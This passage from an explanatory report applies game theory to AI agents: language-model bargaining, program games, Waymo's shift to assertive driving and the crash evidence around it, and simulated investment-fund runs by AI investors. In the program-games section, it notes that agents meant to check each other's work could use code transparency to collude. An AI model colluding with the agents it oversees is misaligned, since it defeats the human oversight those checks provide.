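The offers behind these totals were very different. The next table shows how much, on average, the player who made an offer stood to gain from it in the three-colour game, and how many chips were offered for each chip requested. Offers that no other player accepted, for whatever reason, count as rejected.

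| Player making the offer | Gain, accepted | Gain, rejected | Chips offered, accepted | Chips offered, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

People's accepted offers were close to one for one, although they were dealing with anonymous strangers and had no reputation to protect. GPT-4o offered many chips for few, and other copies usually accepted. It often gave up chips that it could have used for a better trade later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by trading away nine red chips, then lacked the ten red chips needed for an offer worth $2.00.

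The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often rejected their offers. In this game a rejection wastes a turn but also reveals something about the other players' values. The Bayesian agents could bargain aggressively because their partners didn't hold earlier offers against them and accepted any offer that left them even slightly better off.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often turn down low offers, even though they would gain by accepting. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that several studies found the same behaviour in language models that had no explicit instruction to maximise their payoff, to a degree that varied with the model and prompt. A Bayesian trader that assumed people would accept any gain could lose many deals.

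The study cannot show how large that loss would be, because no group mixed people with machines. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who notice a language model's generosity may start to demand more. Repeated dealings with very demanding agents could also weaken people's own habit of making fair offers. Both language models date from 2024, so current ones may bargain quite differently. As in the Bargaining Table, bargainers with similar scores differed in important ways.

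### A shared random signal

Agents that cannot agree on who should get their way may be able to leave it to chance. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) gives the example of two drivers at a junction. The numbers in the example are costs, so lower is better and a negative number is a benefit.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver stops |
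|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
| **Stop** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A signal shows "go" to one driver and "stop" to the other, with each driver equally likely to see either. A driver who sees "stop" knows the other will go, so stopping costs 1 and going would cost 5. A driver who sees "go" knows the other will stop, so going costs −1 and stopping would cost 1. Neither driver gains by disobeying the signal, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver's average cost is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0.

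The drivers could also randomise privately. In that equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/3, so both go one time in nine, and each loses 1 on average. In the concert game, private randomising gives average payoffs of 1.33 and 0.67, while a shared fair coin gives 3 and 1.5. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses private randomising as the benchmark for language models without a shared signal. A pair that beats it must be coordinating in some other way.

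A shared signal works only if both agents can see it, give it the same meaning and accept its odds. Equal odds are easy to accept at the junction because the drivers' positions are symmetric, but the players' positions in the concert game are not. An agent that maximises the total values the coin flip at 4.5 and Bach at 5, while an agent that protects the worse-off player values the coin flip at 1.5 and Stravinsky at 2. Each has to accept a result that its own welfare function ranks below the best. Taking turns gives the same averages without a signal, but it gives both agents the same reason to object.

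### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents have an option that people lack, which is to inspect each other's programs before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe two programs that can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

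- CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays.
- DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one within a set length, it cooperates.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each owner 3 and mutual betrayal gives each 1. If two owners both use CliqueBot and one switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot betrays it and the owner who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither gains by switching. But CliqueBot betrays even a program that differs from it only in spacing. DupocBot can cooperate with programs written differently. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2022 result showing that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate.

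For this to work, each program must see the code that the other will actually run, and the proof system must never prove anything false. Companies that keep their models on private servers don't meet the first condition. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied partial transparency, where a program knows only something about its counterpart, such as which family of models it belongs to. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation increased with transparency. They see this partly as a danger, because agents that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

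Reading code has also proved difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the most successful entries ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models wrote programs that analysed the other player's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to approximately interpret another agent's program. An approximate reading is more practical than a proof, but it can be wrong, so it does not protect a cooperative agent from exploitation the way DupocBot's proof does.

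Agents that can read each other's programs perfectly can still disagree about what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that bargaining problems remain prone to miscoordination and examines a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. This changes the agents' instructions so that no owner ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the bargaining would have gone.

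In the concert game, for instance, the owners could arrange that a failed match leads to a fallback deal worth 1 to the Bach lover and 0.5 to the Stravinsky lover, instead of nothing. Each side would still get more by giving in than from the fallback, but would lose less if the match failed, so the arrangement is safe only if the agents do not become more stubborn. The owners must also agree on which fallback to use. A deal worth 0.5 to the Bach lover and 0.9 to the Stravinsky lover would also be better for both than nothing, and the Stravinsky lover would prefer it.

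## Driverless cars and the drivers around them

Bargaining agents can exchange offers before they settle, but two cars that reach a junction together have only a few seconds and almost no way to communicate except by moving. A misjudgment also has much worse consequences. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has put thousands of human drivers in this situation with its driverless cars, and in 2025 it changed the cars' strategy.

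### Two cars at a junction

Suppose a person and a driverless car arrive at a junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In each pair of payoffs, the person's comes first.

| | Driverless car waits | Driverless car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person waits** | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |
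| **Person goes** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Whoever goes first gains 2 and the other gets 0. If both wait, each loses a little time. If both go, they crash or have to brake very hard. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, one where the person goes first and one where the car does, and each side prefers the one where it goes first.

Let *p* be the probability that the driverless car yields. The person's expected payoff is 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10 from going and −*p* from waiting. Going is better only if 12*p* − 10 > −*p*, which means *p* > 10/13, or about 77 percent.

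If the company's cars yield 90 percent of the time, a driver who goes has an expected payoff of 0.8, compared with −0.9 for waiting. If a software update lowers the rate to 50 percent, a driver who has not noticed keeps going, and the expected payoff falls to 12 × 0.5 − 10 = −4. The update is also bad for the company's cars until drivers notice the change.

| | Person's payoff | Car's payoff |
|---|---|---|
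| Car yields 90% of the time, person goes | 0.8 | −1 |
| Car yields 50% of the time, person still goes | −4 | −5 |
| Car yields 50% of the time, person has learned to wait | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The company therefore gains from a firmer style in the long run, but only after a period in which both sides do worse than before. That period could be long. A driver who had met the fleet 100 times and judged it by the average of all encounters would need 49 more at the new rate before the estimate fell below 10/13. Most people would probably learn faster from a near miss, but near misses are dangerous.

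### "Confidently assertive"

The payoffs and yielding rates above are illustrative, but Waymo did change how its cars drive. For years they were known for being polite. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited for the other to go. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, where the streets get busy, and said that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

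Ludwick also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. A human driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Residents noticed other changes. One resident followed two Waymos through a tunnel as both changed lanes at the same time, and compared them to aggressive New York taxis. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian crossing a road, was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had described the same habit in June, noting that most human drivers do it even though it is technically illegal.

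One night in September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after it made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers could not write a ticket because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver.

One regular passenger saw the change as an improvement. She told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck behind double-parked cars, but that they now drove at least as well as an Uber driver. These anecdotes don't show how often the cars yielded before or after the change, but they do suggest whose expectations were most likely to be wrong. Someone who has spent two years learning that Waymos always give way has to unlearn it, while a visitor who treats a Waymo like any other car may find the new style easier to predict.

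### Do people keep driving into cautious cars?

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. At first, this seems to support the common complaint that robot cars get rear-ended because they brake when nobody expects it.

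In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in the same cities. They found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

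| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Struck from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Struck from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Both findings can be true because one is a share of crashes and the other is a rate per mile. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes of nearly every other kind. For example, they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than people did. They were also rear-ended less often than people were, but the difference was smaller, so these crashes made up a larger share of their total. A careful driver can avoid running a red light but has less control over the car behind.

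Waymo's own figures through December 2025 show the same pattern on a larger scale. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 262 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the distance its cars covered, and its cars had 10. Its cars had 57 front-to-rear injury crashes, regardless of which car hit the other, compared with an expected 102 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes made up about 15 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and about 47 percent of Waymo's.

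The 40 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 Waymo crashes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a crash rate 65 percent lower than human drivers' to one 3 percent higher. The data also end before the change in driving style. The 78 later crashes can't show how Waymo compared with human drivers after that change, because there is no accompanying count of how often human drivers had the same kinds of crash.

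Neither figure measures how often people misread a Waymo's intentions. Of the 48 vehicles that hit a Waymo from behind, 24 hit one that had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where every driver should expect a car to stop. Those drivers may have been looking at their phones. Drivers are more likely to have misread the Waymo in the six crashes where it was yielding to someone, and in a couple where it may have braked for something that wasn't there. In one of the latter, the car stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". In another, it started to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights.

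Crash counts also leave out misunderstandings that end in honking or a half-minute delay, and they can even miss serious crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison with human drivers excludes such crashes because police data do not count untouched vehicles either.

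### What a stop means

Finding misunderstandings that do not end in a crash requires watching traffic. *The Halting Problem* (Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, 2023) examines 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes one example from the study. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. As the car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family took this as permission and began to cross, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

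The family and the car first both waited and then both went, which are the two bad outcomes in the junction game. The adults' wave meant "you go". The car's stop seemed to mean "no, you go", as it would have from a human driver, but the software was probably just doing the safe thing near pedestrians.

In the videos discussed in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024), the cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping. A slow driver at a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place could be enough. People sort out such situations with a gesture, a glance or the horn, which the cars could not use. *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (Stockholm University, 2026) reports a similar problem in more recent filming in the United States. Brown describes cars that stop at a four-way junction, take a long time to decide, and then set off at the same moment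 as somebody else, so they have to stop again. Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, adds that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other people will still interpret a car's stop, even if the car stopped only because its software was uncertain.

Videos chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often it goes wrong. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, took a more systematic approach, using about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. The recordings came from Waymo's cars and from an older test fleet run by Lyft. For each encounter, the researchers calculated the hardest braking that the second car would have needed to stop before the point where the two paths met. A car travelling at speed *v* at a distance *d* from that point needs a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. They also measured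 the time between the first car leaving the point and the second arriving. These are the averages for cars whose paths crossed:

| First car, second car | Braking needed, Waymo data | Braking needed, Lyft data | Time between, Waymo data | Time between, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Robot car, person | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 3.8 s | 3.9 s |
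| Person, robot car | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² | 5.3 s | 7.4 s |

People who went second needed to brake harder when a robot car went first than when another person did. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that they couldn't tell whether the robot car was yielding and so slowed down late. The videos fit that explanation, but people would also have needed to brake harder if the robot cars had pulled out more boldly, and the researchers treat this measure as a sign of how aggressive the first car was. The average braking needed was gentle in every case. The last row gives clearer evidence of hesitation. A Lyft car that went second reached the crossing point more than seven seconds after the person had left it, long enough to leave a third driver unsure what it was doing.

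### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

If everyone knows that a car will always yield, the car never gets to go first in the junction game. Millard-Ball made this argument about pedestrians in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. On most streets, pedestrians give way to cars even where they have the right of way, because they cannot be sure that the driver will stop. A risk-averse car removes that doubt, and according to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model implies that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. This might make neighbourhoods better for walking, but it could also make driverless cars so slow in cities that few people want to use them.

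The prediction depends on what people believe about the cars, and experiments suggest that these beliefs strongly affect how people drive. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reviews studies of the gaps that drivers accept when they pull out or overtake in front of another vehicle. In two studies, researchers told participants how the automated cars behaved, and participants accepted shorter gaps in front of those cars. In three other studies and the paper's own overtaking experiment, participants received no such information and treated automated and human-driven cars alike. Many people may not notice that a car is driverless. In interviews for *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), many cyclists said they had paid more attention to how the car moved than to whether anyone was driving it.

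On real roads, people have had time to form their own beliefs about driverless cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a nearby human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven vehicle. The difference was about the same among cut-ins at similar speeds.

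Drivers may have been exploiting the Waymos, or they may have judged, correctly, that a Waymo would brake smoothly. Other details fit exploitation less well. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1 percent) than in front of human drivers (14.4 percent). Waymos also leave more room ahead of them, which changes who can cut in and where. By the paper's definition of relative speed, cars cutting in were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues read this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make way, but a car that is pulling ahead can safely take a shorter gap. The paper is also inconsistent about which car was faster, since elsewhere it describes the Waymo as at least as fast as the car cutting in.

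The clearest evidence of deliberate bullying comes from a simpler setting, an online experiment reported in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). People in the experiment bullied a self-driving car out of its right of way, but repeat offences fell significantly when the car adapted its driving to punish them. Rahmani and colleagues conclude from the braking figures at stop signs that people bullied Waymo's cars less often than Lyft's, probably because Waymo's drove more like people.

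The evidence supports a modest version of the complaint. Some people push in front of cars they expect to yield, but most of the measured differences are small and have other possible explanations. Waymo says it made its cars more assertive because passive cars hold up traffic, and that reason would apply even if bullying were rare.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

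Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop where a car could not proceed without help, though more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops happened in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark signals. At about 5 p.m., staff began to receive more requests than they could handle, and the company suspended its service just before 6.

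SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a harsher account of the same evening. It reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand is consistent with the filing, because 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

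The cars had the right convention for a junction with no working traffic lights, but they failed because they stopped to request confirmation before following it. Like the family, but on a much larger scale, the people around them faced stationary cars that might or might not be about to move. A four-way stop works only if somebody goes, and cars running the same software under the same conditions tend to wait together. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Such a jam is hard to clear if the company's system treats each car as independent.

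Waymo has since changed the procedure so that it can tell the whole fleet when a region has lost power. A manager told city officials that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. These changes should fix the backlog in another power cut, but not necessarily in other kinds of emergency.

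### Driving more like a person

Waymo's remedy is to make its cars behave as other drivers expect, so that nobody has to learn anything new. The difference between the Waymo and Lyft fleets suggests that this can work. But somebody has to decide which human habits to copy, as with the Diplomacy agents that planned around them. People roll through stop signs and edge towards pedestrians, and a fleet that does the same will be easy to predict but will sometimes break the law.

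Drivers also have to believe that the fleet will be firm. In the junction game, a fleet needs to go only slightly more than 23 percent of the time for waiting to become the driver's best response. At 25 percent, a driver who goes expects −1 and one who waits expects −0.75. But drivers may suspect that a robot car will always brake at the last moment. If they are right, they can still win by edging forward. The 2019 bullying experiment did not resolve this problem, and the paper calls for future work on how punishment would interact with a real car's hard-coded safety features.

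A company that makes its cars yield less often could at least announce the change. The studies of accepted gaps suggest that people act on what they hear about automated cars, so drivers who learn that the cars no longer always yield might leave more room. Drivers in San Francisco seem to have learned of the change mainly by encountering it on the road.

### Showing what the car is about to do

Brown and colleagues would rather make the car's intentions clear than give it a human temperament. Brown lists five elements of movement that drivers already use as signals: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A car can combine these to make an offer, accept one, or show that it is in a hurry. A car that means to yield could slow down early and leave an obvious gap, instead of driving up to the line and stopping abruptly. Pelikan stresses that when people make room for the car, it should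 go promptly, because a delay looks like a refusal.

This would have helped the family at the kerb more than assertiveness would. The car needed to recognise the wave, then either go at once or wait until the family had crossed. The idea is appealing but not well tested, since it comes mainly from close study of recordings.

Driverless cars could also use lights or displays on the outside, which can convey messages that movement cannot, but people have to know what the signals mean. A green light on the front of a car could mean "you may go" or "I am going", and as the Hanabi players found, a hint that two people interpret differently can be worse than none. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which field-tested software for reading pedestrians' body language, warns that people will lose confidence in these vehicles if they cannot tell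 whether the information is authentic. The cyclists who watched how the car moved might also never look at a display. It seems better to start with movement and keep lights for the few messages that everyone can learn.

### Rules for cars without drivers

A traffic rule can settle a game of Chicken by specifying who goes first. At a four-way stop, the rule is that whoever arrives first goes first, but when two cars arrive almost together, people rely on small movements and eye contact. A special rule could require the driverless car to yield in those cases. This would select one of the two equilibria, and everyone who knew the rule would know what to expect.

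Requiring driverless cars to yield every tie would also bring back Waymos that give way too readily. At a busy junction where someone else is always arriving, such a car might wait a long time, delaying its passengers and the drivers behind. People would have to recognise a driverless car in time, which gets harder as the sensors become less conspicuous. Two driverless cars that met would each have to yield to the other, so they would need a second rule. Giving driverless cars priority instead would avoid the long waits but make every driver who had not heard of the rule a danger.

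Lawmakers have so far concentrated instead on who is responsible for the car. When the San Bruno police made their stop, California was about to change the law that kept them from citing the car. The same legislation, AB 1777, covers how driverless cars must deal with emergency crews, and San Francisco officials expect Waymo to obey electronic boundaries that keep its cars away from emergency scenes. These rules do not depend on other drivers correctly predicting what a car will do. The ambulance crew on December 20, for example, needed the cars out of its way regardless of what their stops were meant to signal.

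## Runs on investment funds with AI investors

Investors in a mutual fund, which pools people's money to buy assets, often need to do the same as everyone else, unlike two drivers at a junction, who each need to do the opposite of the other. It pays to stay invested if the others stay, but to leave first if they are about to take their money out. Investors can therefore empty a sound fund only because they fear that others will leave, just as depositors can empty a bank. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces its simulated bank runs with the example of Silicon Valley Bank, where depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

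### Why it can pay to leave first

Investors who redeem their shares get that day's value in cash. To pay them, the fund may have to sell assets quickly at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, turned this into a game for AI investors. Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty of them decide at the same moment whether to redeem or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

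2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*).

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. These are the payoffs to one active investor when θ = 0.6:

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from redeeming | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.79 |

An investor who expects fewer than 20 others to redeem should stay, and one who expects more than 20 others to redeem should redeem too. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and investors do better when everyone stays.

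The fund has two equilibria only when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, redeeming is better whatever the other investors do, and above it, staying is better even if all the other active investors leave.

If nobody sees θ exactly and each investor gets a slightly different private estimate of it, the game has a single equilibrium, in which investors redeem if their estimate is below a threshold. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold considers every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 equally likely, and would then earn 1 on average by staying. With these payoffs, the threshold is about 0.57.

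### The investors and the treatments

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning investor starts with no knowledge of the payoffs. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth at each level of θ and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

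new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Training lasted 500,000 rounds, with random actions becoming rarer over time, and the researchers repeated it 25 times.

The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model from May 2025. Each copy received the same written rules, including the payoff formula, and decided once, without practice. The researchers ran this three times.

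Both kinds of investor faced several versions of the game:

- With known returns, everyone sees θ and the fund always pays.
- With default risk, everyone sees θ, but it is now the probability that the fund pays anything to those who stay. The average return is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour.
- With private signals, each investor sees only an estimate of θ, which is off by up to 0.01 in one version and 0.05 in another.

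The researchers also varied the extra assets that the fund must sell to pay redeemers, from 5 to 35 percent.

### How Q-learning investors learned to leave

When returns were known, the Q-learning investors in every training run all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. At this threshold, staying breaks even for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. The investors did not reason their way to the threshold, but they behaved like players in the number-guessing game who reason one step, choosing the best response to opponents who play at random.

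Default risk made the AI investors far more cautious. They redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, although staying is the better choice when θ is above 0.76, whatever the other investors do. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops a learner from trying something again and finding out that it is usually safe.

Suppose θ = 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.6. If an investor's estimate of the payoff from staying starts at 1.6, each default reduces it by a tenth, and five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, so redeeming, which always pays 1, looks better. Once the investor redeems, it sees the good returns that would correct its estimate only when it explores. A default also lowers the estimates of all the investors who stayed, and each investor who leaves lowers the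 payoff for the rest.

The strength of the effect depends on the fund and the training. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2. When a run could leave some redeemers unpaid too, it rose to about 0.95. At θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and then drifted back towards redeeming, but those that learned slowly enough had not drifted back by the end of training. Anand and colleagues accept that the investors would get a more accurate picture if they kept exploring, but consider this unrealistic because training is costly.

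The Q-learning investors deviated less from the theory when they had private signals. They followed it closely when the signals were precise. With less precise signals, they redeemed more than it predicts, because those with bad signals left and lowered the returns of those who stayed.

### How language models came to disagree

Default risk barely affected the language models, which calculated the average payoff and compared it with 1. They also correctly calculated how many redemptions would make leaving worthwhile. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.76, some redeemed and others stayed, even though they all had the same instructions.

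The AI investors differed in what they expected one another to do. At θ = 0.55, staying is better than redeeming only if at most 13 others redeem. Some investors expected the group to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, which implies 14.5 redemptions on average, so they redeemed. Those that planned for the worst case also redeemed. Each decision made sense given its assumptions, but together the decisions did not form an equilibrium. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, so tiny numerical differences between runs of the model must have been enough to change its reasoning.

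Anand and colleagues identified these expectations by having another language model read the investors' written reasoning. They told that model that each investor ultimately commits to one belief, which may have made the reasoning look tidier than it was.

With private signals, every model in the example that the researchers analysed expected the others to redeem below some threshold. The models shared a rule, which made the group easier to predict, but they did not all act alike. At θ = 0.55, with signals off by up to 0.05, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed because they had received different signals. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the central bank's research bulletin, overstates this result when it says that private signals lead language models to take the same action.

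Some of the models recognised the game with private signals as a standard economics problem. The researchers did not test a plain-language version, so noisy news about a real fund might not align expectations in the same way.

Fewer models redeemed in the known-returns game when the prompt called the choices "Action A" and "Action B" and did not mention a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language brings out a caution that models learn in training. If so, it is puzzling that the risk of getting nothing back hardly changed the models' decisions.

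### One fund, two kinds of investor

Neither kind of investor is always the safer one. The table compares them at two levels of θ when everyone sees its value.

| Fund | Equilibria | Q-learning investors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6, known returns | All stay or all redeem | All stay | Some redeem |
| θ = 0.6, default risk | All stay or all redeem | All redeem | Some redeem |
| θ = 0.8, known returns | All stay | All stay | All stay |
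| θ = 0.8, default risk | All stay | Most or all redeem | All stay |

Suppose a person replaces one active investor in the fund, with θ = 0.6, and stays, expecting everyone else to stay too and to get 1.20. If the other active investors are Q-learning programs that have trained with default risk, they all leave and the person gets 0.79 on average, 0.41 less than expected. If they are language models and 10 of them leave, the person gets about 1.13, which is 0.07 less than expected. The fund's accounts would look the same in both cases, so the person would need to know something about the other investors to tell the two cases apart.

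### What people do in similar games

The study included no human investors, so it compares the AI investors with a theory of how people should behave. In experiments, people sometimes depart from such theories too.

In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had 345 students play in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe payment and a larger one that they would receive only if enough others chose it too. The researchers were studying currency crises, but taking the safe payment plays the same role as redeeming from a fund. When everyone saw the same information, 24 of 26 groups settled on a clear point above which they switched to the risky option. In one version, the risky option was worth choosing from 20 upwards if everybody chose it, and the theory of private signals put the threshold at 44. The groups switched at about 40 on average.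 In a second version, with a higher safe payment, the risky option was worth choosing from 50 upwards, the theory put the threshold at 64, and the groups switched at about 53. The students took more risk than the theory predicted, especially in the second version.

Anand and colleagues write that language models, "unlike human investors", do not naturally share expectations. The students did come to share expectations, but they had eight rounds of practice with each safe payment, made ten decisions in every round and saw the results, while the language models decided only once. A fair comparison would give both the same practice.

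People do not always settle on the good equilibrium either. In *Bank runs as coordination failures* (2009), Garratt and Keister found that runs were rare when participants knew how many depositors would need their money early, but frequent when that number was uncertain. In *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures* (2013), Arifovic, Jiang and Xu found that under some conditions the outcome varied from group to group and depended on what had happened earlier.

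The number of investors can also affect whether they run. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of 10 with groups of 75 to 90. When leaving money in the bank was risky enough, the large groups settled only on running, while the small ones did not. A simulation with 30 active investors may therefore be a poor guide to a fund with thousands.

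### Newer models and real funds

Fu and colleagues tested seven newer models in a different game, where 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. The bank would survive if they left their money in, but it failed in 77 percent of games. It failed every time with four of the models, including a Claude Sonnet model and two GPT models, and survived all five games with a DeepSeek model. Even under easier financial conditions, the bank survived only 3 of 20 games with the four models the researchers retested.

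The design probably made runs more likely. Depositors stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the decision at random. A depositor that states 5 percent in each of 12 rounds has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point, even if it would have stayed in every round when asked for a yes or no. The failure rate is therefore not a forecast for real banks. The differences between models still show that results from one DeepSeek model do not apply to language models in general.

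It is also unclear how many real funds face investors like these. According to the research bulletin, trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 percent of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. But trading shares on an exchange differs from redeeming a stake in a fund, and trading firms may use more sophisticated methods than Q-learning. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group report in which 56 percent of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of the AI users, 37 percent had used it for investment research and recommendations. Most of them presumably still made the final decision themselves.

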